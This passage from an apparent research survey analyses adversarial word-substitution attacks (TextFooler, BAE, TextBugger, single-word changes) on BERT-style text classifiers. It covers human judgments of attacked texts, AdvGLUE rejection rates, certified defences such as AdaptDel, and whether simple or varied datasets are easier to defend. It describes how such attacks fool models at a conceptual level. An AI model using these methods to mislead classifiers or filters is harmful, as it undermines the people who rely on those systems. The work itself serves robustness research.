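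The candidate lists of other attacks contained even fewer synonyms. Of a word's thirty nearest neighbours in the word vectors TextFooler uses, an average of 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense, and about 27 were neither synonyms, antonyms nor forms of the same word. Two methods that use BERT to generate substitutes did even worse, and occasionally produced antonyms.

The similarity filters do not fix this. Chiang and Lee found that word-vector similarity scored 0.627 at separating synonyms in the right sense from synonyms in the wrong one, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Sentence similarity was no better. Replacing words with antonyms lowered it about as much as replacing them with synonyms. Even replacing them with random common words mostly left it above 0.80, and attacks often set their threshold at 0.85 or lower.

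These results do not show that three quarters of the attacks on AG News were unfair. Chiang and Lee used a program to decide which sense a word had, and WordNet draws fine distinctions between senses. More importantly, a wrong synonym can spoil a sentence without changing its label, because a clumsy report of a football match is still about sport. Whether an adversarial example is valid depends on how people would label the altered text, and this varies with the task.

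### How people read attacked texts

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people to label reviews of up to 50 words from three sentiment datasets. Their answers matched the official label 88.8% of the time for original texts and 71.9% of the time for altered texts that had fooled the model. The 17-point difference is a better estimate of the damage from the attacks than the 28% mismatch rate, because people also disagree with some labels of unaltered reviews.

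The share of answers that still matched depended heavily on the attack. For TextFooler it was 85.9%, not significantly below the figure for original texts, so TextFooler's success rates of around 90% on sentiment datasets mostly reflect real model failures, at least on short reviews. For BAE and CLARE, which both use a language model to suggest words, only 55.4% matched, hardly better than guessing between two labels. This fits Chiang and Lee's finding that BERT's suggestions include antonyms.

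The participants suspected that a computer had altered 60.3% of the attacked texts and 21.4% of the originals. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) later found a smaller difference in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, in which people rated film reviews from 1 (surely written by a person) to 5 (surely altered). Originals averaged 2.05 and attacked texts 2.42. Texts from TextFooler averaged 2.24, and their difference from the originals just missed statistical significance.

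Tonni and colleagues point out that if every score above 1 counts as suspicion, 71% of the attacked texts look suspicious, closer to the 60.3% in the earlier study. But by that rule 61% of the originals look suspicious too, so the gap is only 10 points, compared with 39 in the earlier study. The instructions also affected the scores. When Tonni and colleagues told a second group of raters that most of the texts had been altered, the average score for originals rose to 2.42, the same as attacked texts had received without this hint.

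Readers are stricter when they can see both versions. In *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness* (2025), the same three researchers showed people original texts beside TextFooler's versions, with the changed words marked. Raters called only 17% of the altered film reviews and 10% of the altered customer reviews from the website Trustpilot "very close" to the original. Changes to names did the most harm, as when the program turned the country China into "porcelain". The Trustpilot classifier had to guess the reviewer's gender, so even this change did not affect the correct label, though it would if the question were where something happened.

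### Rejection rates by task

All of these readers judged reviews. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared five tasks by running eight automatic attacks on SST-2, QQP, QNLI, RTE and MNLI. It kept a successful adversarial example only if it also fooled two other models and, for word-level attacks, changed at most 15% of the words. Five people then labelled each remaining text, which passed if at least four of them chose the original label.

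The average rejection rates were 85.8% for SST-2, 87.1% for RTE, 93.4% for MNLI, 94.9% for QNLI and 96.1% for QQP. These rates include the 60 to 80% of examples that two automatic filters removed before anyone read them. Of the examples left, 30 to 40% failed because the annotators disagreed and 20 to 30% because the label had changed. The rates therefore don't measure how many examples changed the meaning or misled people, although the abstract describes around 90% of them that way.

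The averages also exaggerate the differences between tasks. They weight every attack equally, including AdvFever, which succeeded on only 0.57% of SST-2 texts and had an unusually low rejection rate there. Weighting each attack by how often it succeeded gives rejection rates of about 90% for SST-2 and RTE and 94 to 95% for the other three tasks.

Comparing two attacks is more informative. TextFooler replaces words with supposed synonyms, while TextBugger, as used here, misspells them. A misspelling rarely changes the meaning, because a reader can usually recognise "fo01ish" as "foolish". Agreement in the table is Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if annotators agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. It was calculated before any texts were removed because of the annotators' verdicts.

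| Task | Rejected, TextFooler (%) | Rejected, TextBugger (%) | Agreement, TextFooler | Agreement, TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 90.6 | 90.0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| RTE | 89.2 | 88.3 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| MNLI | 97.6 | 87.1 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| QNLI | 95.9 | 92.9 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| QQP | 96.5 | 89.9 | 0.27 | 0.38 |

On SST-2, misspelled texts and texts with substituted words were rejected at nearly the same rate. On MNLI, 12.9% of the misspelled texts survived, but only 2.4% of those with substituted words did. QQP shows a similar but smaller gap. This pattern is consistent with word substitutions changing the correct answer more often in inference and paraphrase tasks than in sentiment tasks. The automatic filters could also have caused part of the gap, since substitutions may transfer less well to other models on these tasks. RTE does not show the gap, possibly because it merges "neutral"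 and "contradiction" into one label.

### Why one word matters more in inference

The premise "A nurse is feeding a baby" entails the hypothesis "A nurse is feeding a child". If an attacker replaces "child" with "boy", a close neighbour in most word-vector spaces, the entailment no longer holds, because the baby may be a girl. A model that switches from "entailment" to "neutral" is right, but the benchmark records a successful attack. The same replacement in a 200-word film review would not affect the verdict on the film.

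A small calculation with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose that each substitution has a one-in-five chance of reversing the clue it touches. If the answer depends on a single clue, one substitution changes the correct label in 20% of cases. If a review contains nine equally strong clues and the majority decides, the attacker can replace all nine and still change the correct label in only about 2% of cases. (Block sensitivity, discussed later with the complexity of tasks, measures this property of a text.)

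Edits that change a text's correct label limit what any defence can achieve. Against a perfect model, these are the only edits that change the answer, and the attack will find some of them. If it finds one for 30% of the texts, the model scores only 70% under attack, because its answers are still compared with the original labels. This could partly explain why defences recover little of the lost accuracy on inference datasets. On QNLI, where DiffuseDef recovered much less of the lost accuracy than on AG News or IMDB, annotators agreed on TextFooler's texts barely more often than chance, so many of these texts may have no clear answer. But QNLI also had the lowest agreement for misspelled texts, so its questions may be hard for annotators even without an attack.

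The scoring can also overstate how well a defence works. If a substitution turns a paraphrase into a pair with different meanings, a model that ignores the change keeps the old label, which is now wrong, and is counted as robust. This could explain some of the large recovery on MRPC under temperature scaling. Label-changing edits can therefore make a dataset look harder or easier to defend, depending on how much the defence makes the model ignore them.

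Wang, Xu and colleagues tested defences on their filtered benchmark. Adversarial training with FreeLB raised RoBERTa's accuracy by 17 points on RTE, 10 on QNLI and 3 on SST-2, but lowered it by 15 points on QQP and by 19 and 12 on the two MNLI test sets. Inference tasks were therefore not uniformly harder to defend once people had checked most of the examples. However, this test was easier in one respect, because the examples came from attacks on other models and nobody searched for new ones against the defended model.

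None of these studies had people label both attacked inference pairs and attacked long reviews produced under the same limits, so the share of recorded failures that are not real failures is unknown for both kinds of text.

### Different attacks succeed on different texts

The ranking of datasets can also depend on the attack used. In the AdvGLUE experiments, before any filtering, TextFooler had an attack success rate of 95% on SST-2, its highest on any of the five tasks. BERT-Attack, which uses BERT to generate substitute words, had a success rate of 40% on SST-2, its lowest. On RTE, the two attacks differed by less than four percentage points.

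The same is true of single texts. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, tried to predict which texts are easy to attack. They defined a text's attackability by the smallest change that fools the model:

$$\hat{\delta} = \min_{\tilde{x} \in A,\; F(\tilde{x}) \neq F(x)} G(x, \tilde{x}),$$

where $F$ is the model, $A$ the set of versions that the attack's rules allow, and $G$ the distance in meaning between the original $x$ and the altered text $\tilde{x}$. For TextFooler, they called a text attackable if this distance was below 0.15 and robust if it was above 0.35.

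Raina and Gales trained small neural networks to detect attackable texts from three models' internal representations, then tested them on a fourth model, Electra. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of attackable texts a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. On texts from SST-2's source that were attackable for all four models, the detector scored 0.28, compared with about 0.11 for a simple rule based on the models' confidence. On a dataset of emotions in tweets, the scores were 0.44 and 0.30. But on BAE, an attack not used in training, the detector did no better than the simple rule on either dataset.

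The texts that were easy to attack with TextFooler were mostly not the ones that were easy to attack with BAE. The rank correlation between the two attacks' values of $\hat{\delta}$ was below 0.2 for every model and dataset, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. On the sentiment texts, four attacks each fooled the models 61 to 85% of the time, but at least one of the four succeeded on 96 to 98% of the texts. Raina and Gales attribute this to the attacks' rules. If two attacks allow different substitutes, the set $A$ differs, and so does the nearest adversarial example. The two attacks overlapped slightly more on which texts were robust than on which were easy, but only on the sentiment dataset.

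A text that survives one attack is often vulnerable to another. Comparisons between datasets can still be useful, because two attacks can succeed on different texts and still give similar averages over a thousand of them. In Wang and Lin's benchmark, MRPC was the most vulnerable of the four classification datasets under both TextFooler and TextBugger. But SST-2's move from first place to last in AdvGLUE shows that such agreement needs to be tested with attacks that draw their substitutes from different sources.

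### Certified robustness

A certified defence can be evaluated without choosing an attack, because its guarantee holds against every search method. *AdaptDel* provides such a guarantee, called a certificate, for all edits up to a certain size. It uses randomized smoothing, which classifies many randomly damaged copies of a text and takes a vote.

The system deletes each word with a probability $\psi$, say 0.9, and classifies what is left. It repeats this 1,000 times to choose the most common label and 4,000 times to estimate how often that label wins. The guarantee comes from the overlap between damaged copies. Suppose an attacker replaces $r$ words. With probability $\psi^r$ the system happens to delete all $r$ of them, and what remains is then the same as if the attacker had done nothing. If the winning label gets a share $\mu$ of the votes on the original text, its share $\mu'$ on the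 altered text must satisfy

$$\mu' \ge \mu - (1 - \psi^r).$$

The label still wins as long as the right-hand side is above one half. With $\psi = 0.9$, this holds for up to six replaced words if $\mu = 0.99$ and up to three if $\mu = 0.8$. The certified radius is the largest number of replaced words for which the guarantee holds. The full method also covers inserted and deleted words. It allows for the uncertainty of estimating $\mu$ from a sample, so each certificate holds with at least 95% confidence.

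The method depends on text length by design. Deleting 90% of the words leaves about 23 in a 230-word review, often enough to recognise the verdict, but only one in a ten-word sentence. An earlier method, *CERT-ED* (2024), uses the same deletion rate for every text. *AdaptDel* raises the rate for longer texts so that a similar number of words remains. On IMDB the target is 23 words, so it deletes about 95% of a 500-word review. If the repeated evidence in a long review keeps $\mu$ at 0.99, the formula then allows 14 replaced words instead of six, which is a stronger guarantee.

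Huang and colleagues tested both methods on four datasets, including Yelp, a set of customer reviews with one to five stars. Misclassified texts count as having a radius of zero, which lowers the average radius on datasets with low accuracy. To correct for this, the last column shows the average radius divided by the accuracy.

| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy, *AdaptDel* (%) | Mean radius, *CERT-ED* | Mean radius, *AdaptDel* | Mean radius for correct answers, *AdaptDel* |
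|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 134 | 57.0 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 1.7 |
| IMDB | 231 | 88.0 | 2.35 | 2.86 | 3.3 |
| SpamAssassin | 228 | 97.7 | 5.03 | 6.25 | 6.4 |
| LUN | 270 | 97.9 | 4.94 | 5.65 | 5.8 |

The certified radius is about twice as large on SpamAssassin as on IMDB, although the two datasets have almost the same average length. The gap is just as wide with *CERT-ED*, which uses a fixed deletion rate, so *AdaptDel*'s adjustment to length does not cause it. Neither attack strength nor average length can explain the gap. Spam emails may contain more clues that are each enough to identify them, whereas a film review can mix praise and criticism. Yelp's five labels probably contribute to its low radius, since a few words can separate three stars from four.

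The certified radius still depends on the defence. AdaptDel+, a variant that tunes the deletion rate for different text lengths, nearly doubled the radius on SpamAssassin to 12.35 but left the radius on IMDB at 2.77. A certified radius is a lower limit for one trained system, and a better method of proof may raise it more on some datasets than on others.

A large radius would be undesirable for inference because these certificates cover every possible edit, including the insertion of "not". A model whose answer provably stays the same after any five changes to a ten-word hypothesis would have to be wrong about many of the altered texts. Huang and colleagues tested no inference or paraphrase dataset, so their results cannot show whether SciTail and QNLI are hard to defend for reasons other than the attack and the scoring. A certificate limited to true synonyms would suit such tasks better,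 but it would need a list of substitutes that fit each sentence, and Chiang and Lee found that current attacks do not have one.

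## Does simpler language make a dataset easier to defend?

Certified robustness was twice as high for emails as for film reviews of almost equal length, so something besides length must make spam easier to protect. Simpler language is one possible explanation, but "simple" can mean short sentences, plain syntax, common words or an obvious cue for the label. A text can have any of these properties without the others, and they may affect an attack in opposite ways.

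### Measuring simplicity

Sentence length is a count of words. It differs from text length, since a long film review can consist of short sentences. Readability formulas also take account of how long the words are. *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection ?* (2025) grades texts with the Flesch reading-ease score:

$$206.835 - 1.015\,\frac{W}{S} - 84.6\,\frac{Y}{W},$$

where $W$ is the number of words, $S$ the number of sentences and $Y$ the number of syllables. A higher score means easier reading.

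The twelve-word review about characters in "contrived situations" has a readability score of about 4, because its words average 2.25 syllables. "The people in this film do silly things that no one would do" is one word longer but scores 96. TextFooler changes the classifier's answer on the first review by substituting "engineered circumstances" and "fully", but the readability score stays the same because the new version has exactly as many words and syllables.

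*Examining the Robustness of Large Language Models across Language Complexity* (Zhang, 2025) measures syntactic simplicity with a score that depends on the number of words and clauses in a sentence and the number of words before the main verb.

Researchers often measure how common a word is on the Zipf scale:

$$\text{Zipf}(w) = 3 + \log_{10}(\text{occurrences of } w \text{ per million words}).$$

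Each point is a tenfold difference in frequency. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) count words from 3.5 to 5.5 as common (such as "avoided") and words from 1.2 to 2.2 as very rare (such as "lugged"). Averaging over a sentence pair can hide a difference between the two sentences, so *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) subtracts the average frequency of the premise's verbs from that of the hypothesis's verbs. A model could learn this difference as a shortcut to the label.

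None of these measures takes the label into account. In "a mawkish film", only the rare word, "mawkish", expresses the reviewer's opinion. Finding cues requires comparing labels, for instance by looking for words that occur much more often under one label than under the others, or by observing how easily a model learns each text's label.

### Strong cues, but few of them

The simplicity hypothesis assumes that models learn common cues reliably. In a training set of film reviews, "great" and "bad" appear often, but "mawkish" may appear only once or twice.

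But a short, plain text may contain only one such cue. In "have a great time", an attacker only needs to replace "great" with a word the model misinterprets, because no other word indicates the right label.

In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) counted how often changing one word is enough to fool a classifier. TextFooler fooled BERT on 72.4% of the film-review sentences in MR that it had classified correctly, and changed only one word in 49.2% of these successes. On AG News, the attack succeeded on 65.2% of the texts and changed only one word in 17.0% of the successes. One substitution therefore overturned about 36% of BERT's correct answers on the film reviews and 11% on the news items. Two other attacks, BAE and CLARE, also needed only one change more often on the reviews than on the news items.

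Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues ran a more thorough test, putting every word in BERT's vocabulary at every position in the training texts. In about 16% of cases on the film reviews and 9% on AG News, a given word could change the classifier's answer at one or more positions. This comparison probably exaggerates how fragile the reviews are, because the new word did not have to keep the text's meaning. Putting "awful" into a favourable review can rightly change its label, whereas a single word seldom turns a sports report into business news.

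### Training on the most robust half

The best evidence that plain training texts help comes from Zheng, Xi and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Impacts of Instances on Robustness*. They trained BERT in the ordinary way on SST-2, QQP and AG News and tracked how well it withstood small shifts in the word vectors of each training text. For text $i$, their sensitivity score is the average worst-case error over $T$ passes through the data:

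$$\hat\mu_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta_t}(X_i+\delta),\, y_i\big),$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the model's parameters after pass $t$. They also computed the standard deviation of this error across passes. Texts with a low, steady error counted as robust and texts with a high error as non-robust. Texts whose error varied widely from pass to pass formed a separate group, the "swing" texts. Most of SST-2 was non-robust.

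Zheng and colleagues then trained new models from scratch on half of the data at a time. The table gives each model's percentage accuracy before and during a TextFooler attack. They used the same test set for every model.

| Training data | SST-2, clean | SST-2, attacked | QQP, clean | QQP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 92.1 | 6.1 | 90.1 | 20.8 |
| Most robust half | 91.1 | 23.9 | 75.5 | 28.7 |
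| Most variable half ("swing") | 91.6 | 17.2 | 88.9 | 20.6 |
| Least robust half | 93.1 | 4.7 | 86.2 | 18.3 |
| All, with FreeLB | 91.7 | 29.4 | 90.2 | 27.4 |

On SST-2, dropping the less robust half of the data nearly quadrupled accuracy under attack and lowered clean accuracy by one point. The amount of data cannot explain this gain, because training on the least robust half, which was just as large, gave the worst result. On QQP, training on the robust half raised accuracy under attack by eight points but lowered clean accuracy by almost fifteen, a poor trade-off for most uses. This method appears to beat adversarial training with FreeLB on QQP, but FreeLB reaches 36.4% in another comparison on QQP in the same paper.

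The robust texts from SST-2, whose training set includes sentence fragments, include "have a great time" and "bad writing, bad direction and bad acting". The non-robust ones include "marinated in clichés and mawkish dialogue" and "is tragically". Zheng and colleagues describe the robust texts as having straightforward patterns and most of the others as ambiguous and hard even for people. In the ten examples they print of each kind, the robust texts average about five words and the non-robust ones about six, so the two groups differ in vocabulary more than in length. The robust examples use words like "good", "great" and "lovely", while the non-robust ones use words like "irksome", "cloying" and "mawkish".

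However, nine of the ten robust examples are positive and all ten non-robust ones are negative. If this holds for the whole dataset, the selection also favoured one label, and an attack has more difficulty changing a model's answer when the model already leans towards it. The high clean accuracy on SST-2 suggests that this explains little of the gain there. On QQP, where clean accuracy fell sharply, a similar imbalance could explain part of the gain.

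Texts that are easy to learn are not necessarily robust. Zheng and colleagues also selected the half of the data with the lowest and steadiest error when the word vectors were not shifted. Training on that half gave 12.7% accuracy under attack on SST-2, about half the figure for the robust texts. On QQP it gave 14.5%, worse than training on all the data. Raina and Gales found something similar when they tried to identify film-review sentences that withstand TextFooler on all of their models. A rule based on the models' confidence had an F1 score of about 0.16, compared with 0.30 for their trained detector.

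Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to how quickly BERT learns. It fits the robust texts so fast that its error on them approaches zero before it has learned the features that would survive a change of wording. To prevent this, they applied flooding or label smoothing to the robust half and trained on the other half as usual. With flooding, accuracy under attack on SST-2 rose to 46.0%, and clean accuracy stayed at 91.9%. Applying flooding to the non-robust half instead gave only 11.9% accuracy under attack. The argument that models reliably learn plain cues therefore needs correcting, because BERT learned them quickly but ordinary training did not make full use of them.

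These experiments support simplicity as an explanation within a dataset, where the task, the labels and the source of the texts stay the same, but they do not establish that a plainer dataset is easier to defend. Zheng and colleagues selected texts for robustness and noticed afterwards that they looked plain, but did not measure plainness. Clear labels may matter more than plain words, since the same selection removes ambiguous texts. The test texts were also no plainer than before, whereas a dataset of plain texts would give the attacker plain texts to work on, with few cues in each.

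### Familiar and unfamiliar wording

If models are reliable on wording that is common in their training data, a successful attack should move a text towards rarer wording. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Less is More* using n-grams, sequences of $n$ consecutive words. They measured a text's n-gram frequency as the average number of times its n-grams occur in the training set.

In one of their examples, an attack replaces "impressed" with "stunning" in a sentence that says small children will not be "impressed by this tired retread". "Stunning" is more common in the training data than "impressed", with 22 occurrences against 6. But the two word pairs that contained "impressed" occur once and four times, and the pairs that replace them never occur, so counting single words would miss the change that matters here.

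Lu, Liu and colleagues ran six attacks on three kinds of model, including BERT, using texts from IMDB and AG News. The average frequency of single words fell in 91.3% of the successful adversarial examples, of word pairs in 93.5%, and of three-word sequences in 87.3%. These figures need a baseline, because almost any substitution in natural prose produces a less common sequence. They partly provided one by making random substitutions in IMDB reviews, some that lowered the n-gram frequency and some that raised it. The models did worse on the reviews with rarer sequences, and about as well as before on those with more common ones.

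Lu, Liu and colleagues then turned the finding into a defence. Adversarial training normally uses the model's gradients to find the most damaging mixture of synonyms for each word. They instead steered the mixture towards synonyms that form rare word pairs. Averaged over three models and three attacks, accuracy under attack rose from 10.7% to 69.3% on IMDB and from 59.1% to 85.5% on AG News, within about a point of the gradient-based version. The defence recovered about three quarters of the accuracy lost to the attacks on each dataset. These results are probably optimistic, since attackers and defenders used the same list of substitutes, but they suggest that much of the benefit of adversarial training comes from practice with unusual wording.

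This does not make plain datasets safer. Phrase frequency can drop more in a text full of common phrases than in one that is already unusual, so plain text may give an attacker more opportunity. The counts also come from the training set rather than from English in general, so if a classifier is trained on technology news, a technical phrase can be common in its training set and an everyday phrase can be absent.

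Larger language models are trained on far more text, and the rarity of words in itself seems to harm some of their abilities very little. White and Arase gave open models, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, pairs of sentences and checked whether they assigned a higher probability to the only grammatical one. As the words went from common to very rare, the models assigned the sentences steadily lower probabilities, but accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 points. It fell more where the answer depended on the properties of a particular word, such as whether a verb can take an object. Sentiment also depends on particular words, so a rare synonym could do more harm there than this average suggests.

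*LongTail-Swap* (2025) reports a much sharper decline from frequent to rare words. One possible reason is that it measures rarity in a known training corpus, whereas White and Arase used estimates for English in general. If so, the important factor is again how often a word appeared in the model's own training data.

Unusual wording can also make large models answer incorrectly. In *Adam's Law*, Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite school maths problems in more common and in less common words, and kept only the pairs that three annotators all judged to have the same meaning. DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model, solved 71.5% of the problems in common wording and 63.6% in rarer wording. Accuracy fell by about as much for two other models from that year. Whenever a model solved the rarer version, it also solved the common one, so the rarer wording turned 9 to 12% of correct answers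 into wrong ones, even though nobody had searched for wording that would make the models fail. Solving these problems is not a classification task, and nobody attacked the common versions to test how well they would hold up.

### Simplified versions of the same texts

Comparing a text with its simplified version controls for many of the differences between datasets. Anschütz, Mosca and Groh (2024), in *Simpler becomes Harder*, did this with collections in English, German and Italian that people had written or matched by hand. Their English source, Newsela, contains sentences from news articles that experts rewrote at four levels of simplicity. They ran ready-made classifiers for topic, sentiment, emotion, fake news and toxic language on both versions and counted how often the prediction changed.

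Simplifying a text changed the classifier's answer for about 20% of the texts on average, and for up to 50% on Newsela. Stronger simplification led to more changes, but the number of edited characters was only weakly related to the number of classifiers that changed their answer (rank correlations of about 0.35). In an Italian dataset with annotated edits, replacing single words affected the classifiers at least as much as restructuring whole phrases. GPT-3.5, then a leading model, was much more consistent than the specialised classifier on fake news but hardly better on emotion.

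Some of these changes are harmless. The English sentiment classifier gives one to five stars, and when Anschütz and colleagues ignored shifts of a single star, its rate of changed predictions fell by more than 20 points. The strongest simplifications also drop information, and earlier research had found factual errors in such collections, so some predictions should change.

More importantly, the experiment measured consistency, not accuracy. It had no correct labels, so a changed answer could be a new mistake or a correction. No one attacked the two versions to see which was easier to defend. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that plain language is safe regardless of a model's training data. Anschütz and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on too little simplified text. If so, plain wording causes trouble when it is unfamiliar, just as rare wording does.

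There is even less research on syntax. Zhang divided 182 maths solutions by school students at the median syntactic simplicity score and compared four classifiers on the two halves. Each classifier detected a sign of how students plan and organise their work, and its score was the probability that it would rank a random text with the sign above a random text without it. The classifier for turning information into another form, such as an equation, scored 0.82 on the simpler half and 0.68 on the more complex half. The classifier for describing the setting of a problem scored 0.74 on the simpler half and 0.85 on the more complex half. The study is weak evidence about defence because the sample was small and there was no attack, but it shows that the direction of the effect can depend on what the classifier is meant to detect.

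### Comparing whole datasets

Testing whether simpler datasets are easier to defend requires comparing the same defence across datasets. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues did this with an attack that changes exactly one word. The attack first finds the words that most often change a classifier's answer, then tries the top fifty at every position and keeps the result that best preserves fluency and meaning. Their defence trains the classifier on texts in which one word is replaced with a random word, a word chosen using the classifier's gradients, or a word typical of another label. The recovered shares in the table are calculated from their results.

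| Dataset | Average words | ASR on BERT, no defence (%) | ASR on BERT, with defence (%) | Share recovered, BERT (%) | Share recovered, DistilBERT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 43 | 82.7 | 33.7 | 60 | 52 |
| MR | 32 | 93.5 | 61.8 | 34 | −1 |
| Hate speech | 23 | 92.1 | 64.4 | 30 | 27 |
| SST-2 | 20 | 82.1 | 68.8 | 16 | 14 |

With BERT, the recovered share is smaller for datasets with shorter texts. This pattern does not hold with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, where the two film-review datasets swap ranks. Only AG News keeps its rank, with the highest share for both models. One changed word also makes up more of a 20-word text than of a 43-word text, and the SST-2 classifier was unusually weak, with a clean accuracy of 80.6%.

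Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their method with label smoothing recovered 81% of the accuracy lost to TextFooler on AG News, 48% on SST-2 and 34% on QQP. In the same experiments, however, FreeLB recovered slightly more on SST-2 than on AG News. SST-2, whose texts are among the shortest, also had the highest attack success rate of the six tasks in the LLAMOS tests, with and without the purifier.

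Short texts therefore show no advantage, and they may be harder to defend because they contain fewer cues. AG News and SST-2 differ in task and number of labels as well as length, so comparing them doesn't prove that brevity causes the difference. The evidence is strongest for simplicity in the sense of a clear cue in familiar words, but it covers only training texts within a single task. None of the experiments with attacks measured plain syntax or readability scores, so there is no comparable evidence for either.

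## Does varied wording help the defender or the attacker?

Familiar wording helps a classifier. Varied training texts may therefore prepare it for an attacker's synonyms, but when a label can be worded in very many ways, the training texts miss more of them.

Suppose that a label has $V$ equally common wordings and that each of $n$ training texts uses one of them at random. The expected share of wordings that never appear in training is

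$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{V}\right)^n.$$

If a task allows 100 equally common wordings, 500 training texts will miss less than 1% of them, but if it allows 1,000, the same number of texts will miss about 61%. Covering the 1,000 wordings equally well would take about 5,000 texts. In practice some wordings are rarer than others, which favours the attacker because the rare ones are the most likely to be missing from the training texts. On this account, the variety of the training texts matters only relative to the variety that the task allows.

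Opinions can be worded indirectly in many ways. A critic can condemn a film with irony ("just what the world needed, another sequel"), with understatement ("not the best use of two hours") or in the middle of praise ("lovely to look at and a chore to sit through"). Even thousands of training reviews may contain nothing like a particular ironic phrase. In the mixed review, the negative verdict depends on the word "chore", and replacing it with "task" might be enough to change a classifier's label to "positive".

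News datasets have a large vocabulary because sports reports name new players every season and technology reports introduce new technical terms. But most of these words indicate a single topic, an article usually contains several of them, and names have few true synonyms. A news dataset could therefore contain more distinct words than a film-review dataset and still be easier to defend.

### Measuring variety

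Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets*, review the measures in use. The simplest is the share of words, or of word pairs, that are different from one another:

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{number of all } n\text{-grams}}.$$

Together, the texts "a dull film" and "a dull plot" contain six words, four of them distinct, and four pairs of adjacent words, three of them distinct. Self-BLEU measures how many word sequences each text shares with the rest of the dataset, so a high score means repetitive wording.

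Other measures convert each text into a vector and compare the vectors. Zhu and colleagues proposed one called DCScore:

$$\text{DCScore} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e^{K_{ij}/\tau}\big|_{j=i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{K_{ij}/\tau}},$$

where $K_{ij}$ is the similarity of texts $i$ and $j$, and $\tau$ sets how much small differences count. Each term shows how easily one could pick a text out from the others. The total is 1 if all $n$ texts are identical and approaches $n$ if they are all clearly different, so it works as a count of effectively different texts.

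Zhu and colleagues criticise word counts for ignoring meaning. But the diversity hypothesis is about different wordings for the same label, so testing it requires a measure that counts "a dull film" and "a tedious movie" as different. The more serious problem is that word counts don't distinguish a new footballer's name from a new way of calling a film boring. Computing the counts separately for each label would help.

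The difference in diversity between two sets of texts can depend heavily on how it is measured. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, compared answers that people and language models wrote to the same questions. On a scale from 0 to 100 based on self-BLEU, the human answers scored 89 for diversity and the models' answers 80. On average distance between sentence vectors, they scored almost the same, at 0.97 and 0.95 out of 1. The models' answers were also about three times as long, and longer texts have more opportunity to overlap.

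### Examples written to fool a model

Automatic attacks change a text in only a few ways, whereas people can write whatever they like. Wallace, Williams and colleagues therefore used human writers in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. Paid online workers read one of ten paragraphs and wrote hypotheses that either followed from it or did not. One group worked without a model, another tried to fool a fixed RoBERTa model, and a third tried to fool one that the researchers retrained after each of 20 rounds. Other workers checked the labels, which left about 7,000 examples per group.

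The researchers then trained a model on each group's examples and tested it on about 1,000 new hypotheses that experts had written about the same paragraphs without trying to fool a model. Training on the examples written against the retrained model gave 84.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for people. It produced 26% fewer errors than training on the examples written without a model, which implies about 79% accuracy for the latter. In the first four rounds, however, the examples written without a model worked best. This fits the coverage argument, since a small but varied training set contains few examples of each wording.

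To compare the three sets of examples, Wallace and colleagues cut them to the same number of hypotheses.

| | No model | Fixed model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Different word pairs | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to the closest other example | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Syntactic complexity | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Reading level (higher is harder) | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
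| Words per hypothesis | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Accuracy from the hypothesis alone (%) | 75.4 | 69.3 | 69.7 |
| Entailment among pairs with high word overlap (%) | 54.2 | 49.2 | 47.3 |

The last two rows measure artefacts, accidental clues that let a model guess the label without comparing the two texts. The examples written against the retrained model were more diverse, more complex and less prone to artefacts, so any of these differences could explain the higher accuracy.

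Even the evidence for greater diversity is weak. These hypotheses were 20% longer than those written without a model but contained only 7.5% more distinct words and 10% more distinct word pairs. The extra length alone could explain both increases. The examples written against the fixed model also gave significantly better accuracy than those written without a model, although they were slightly more similar to one another. They contained fewer artefacts, which is a more plausible explanation for this part of the gain than diversity.

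Wallace and colleagues did not run word-substitution attacks on the trained models. They did test the models on two other inference test sets: the mismatched half of MNLI, and HANS, which catches models that infer entailment from shared words. None of the three sets of examples noticeably improved results on either, so the gain was limited to new hypotheses about familiar paragraphs.

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) came closer to isolating diversity. It used examples from SNLI, an inference dataset based on photo captions, that people had edited to change the label. With the amount of training data fixed, accuracy on MNLI, a different inference dataset, rose as the training data covered more kinds of edit. Collecting more edited examples soon stopped helping, probably because people kept making the same kinds of edit. This supports the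 idea that diversity improves performance on unfamiliar text, but accuracy on MNLI doesn't measure resistance to attack.

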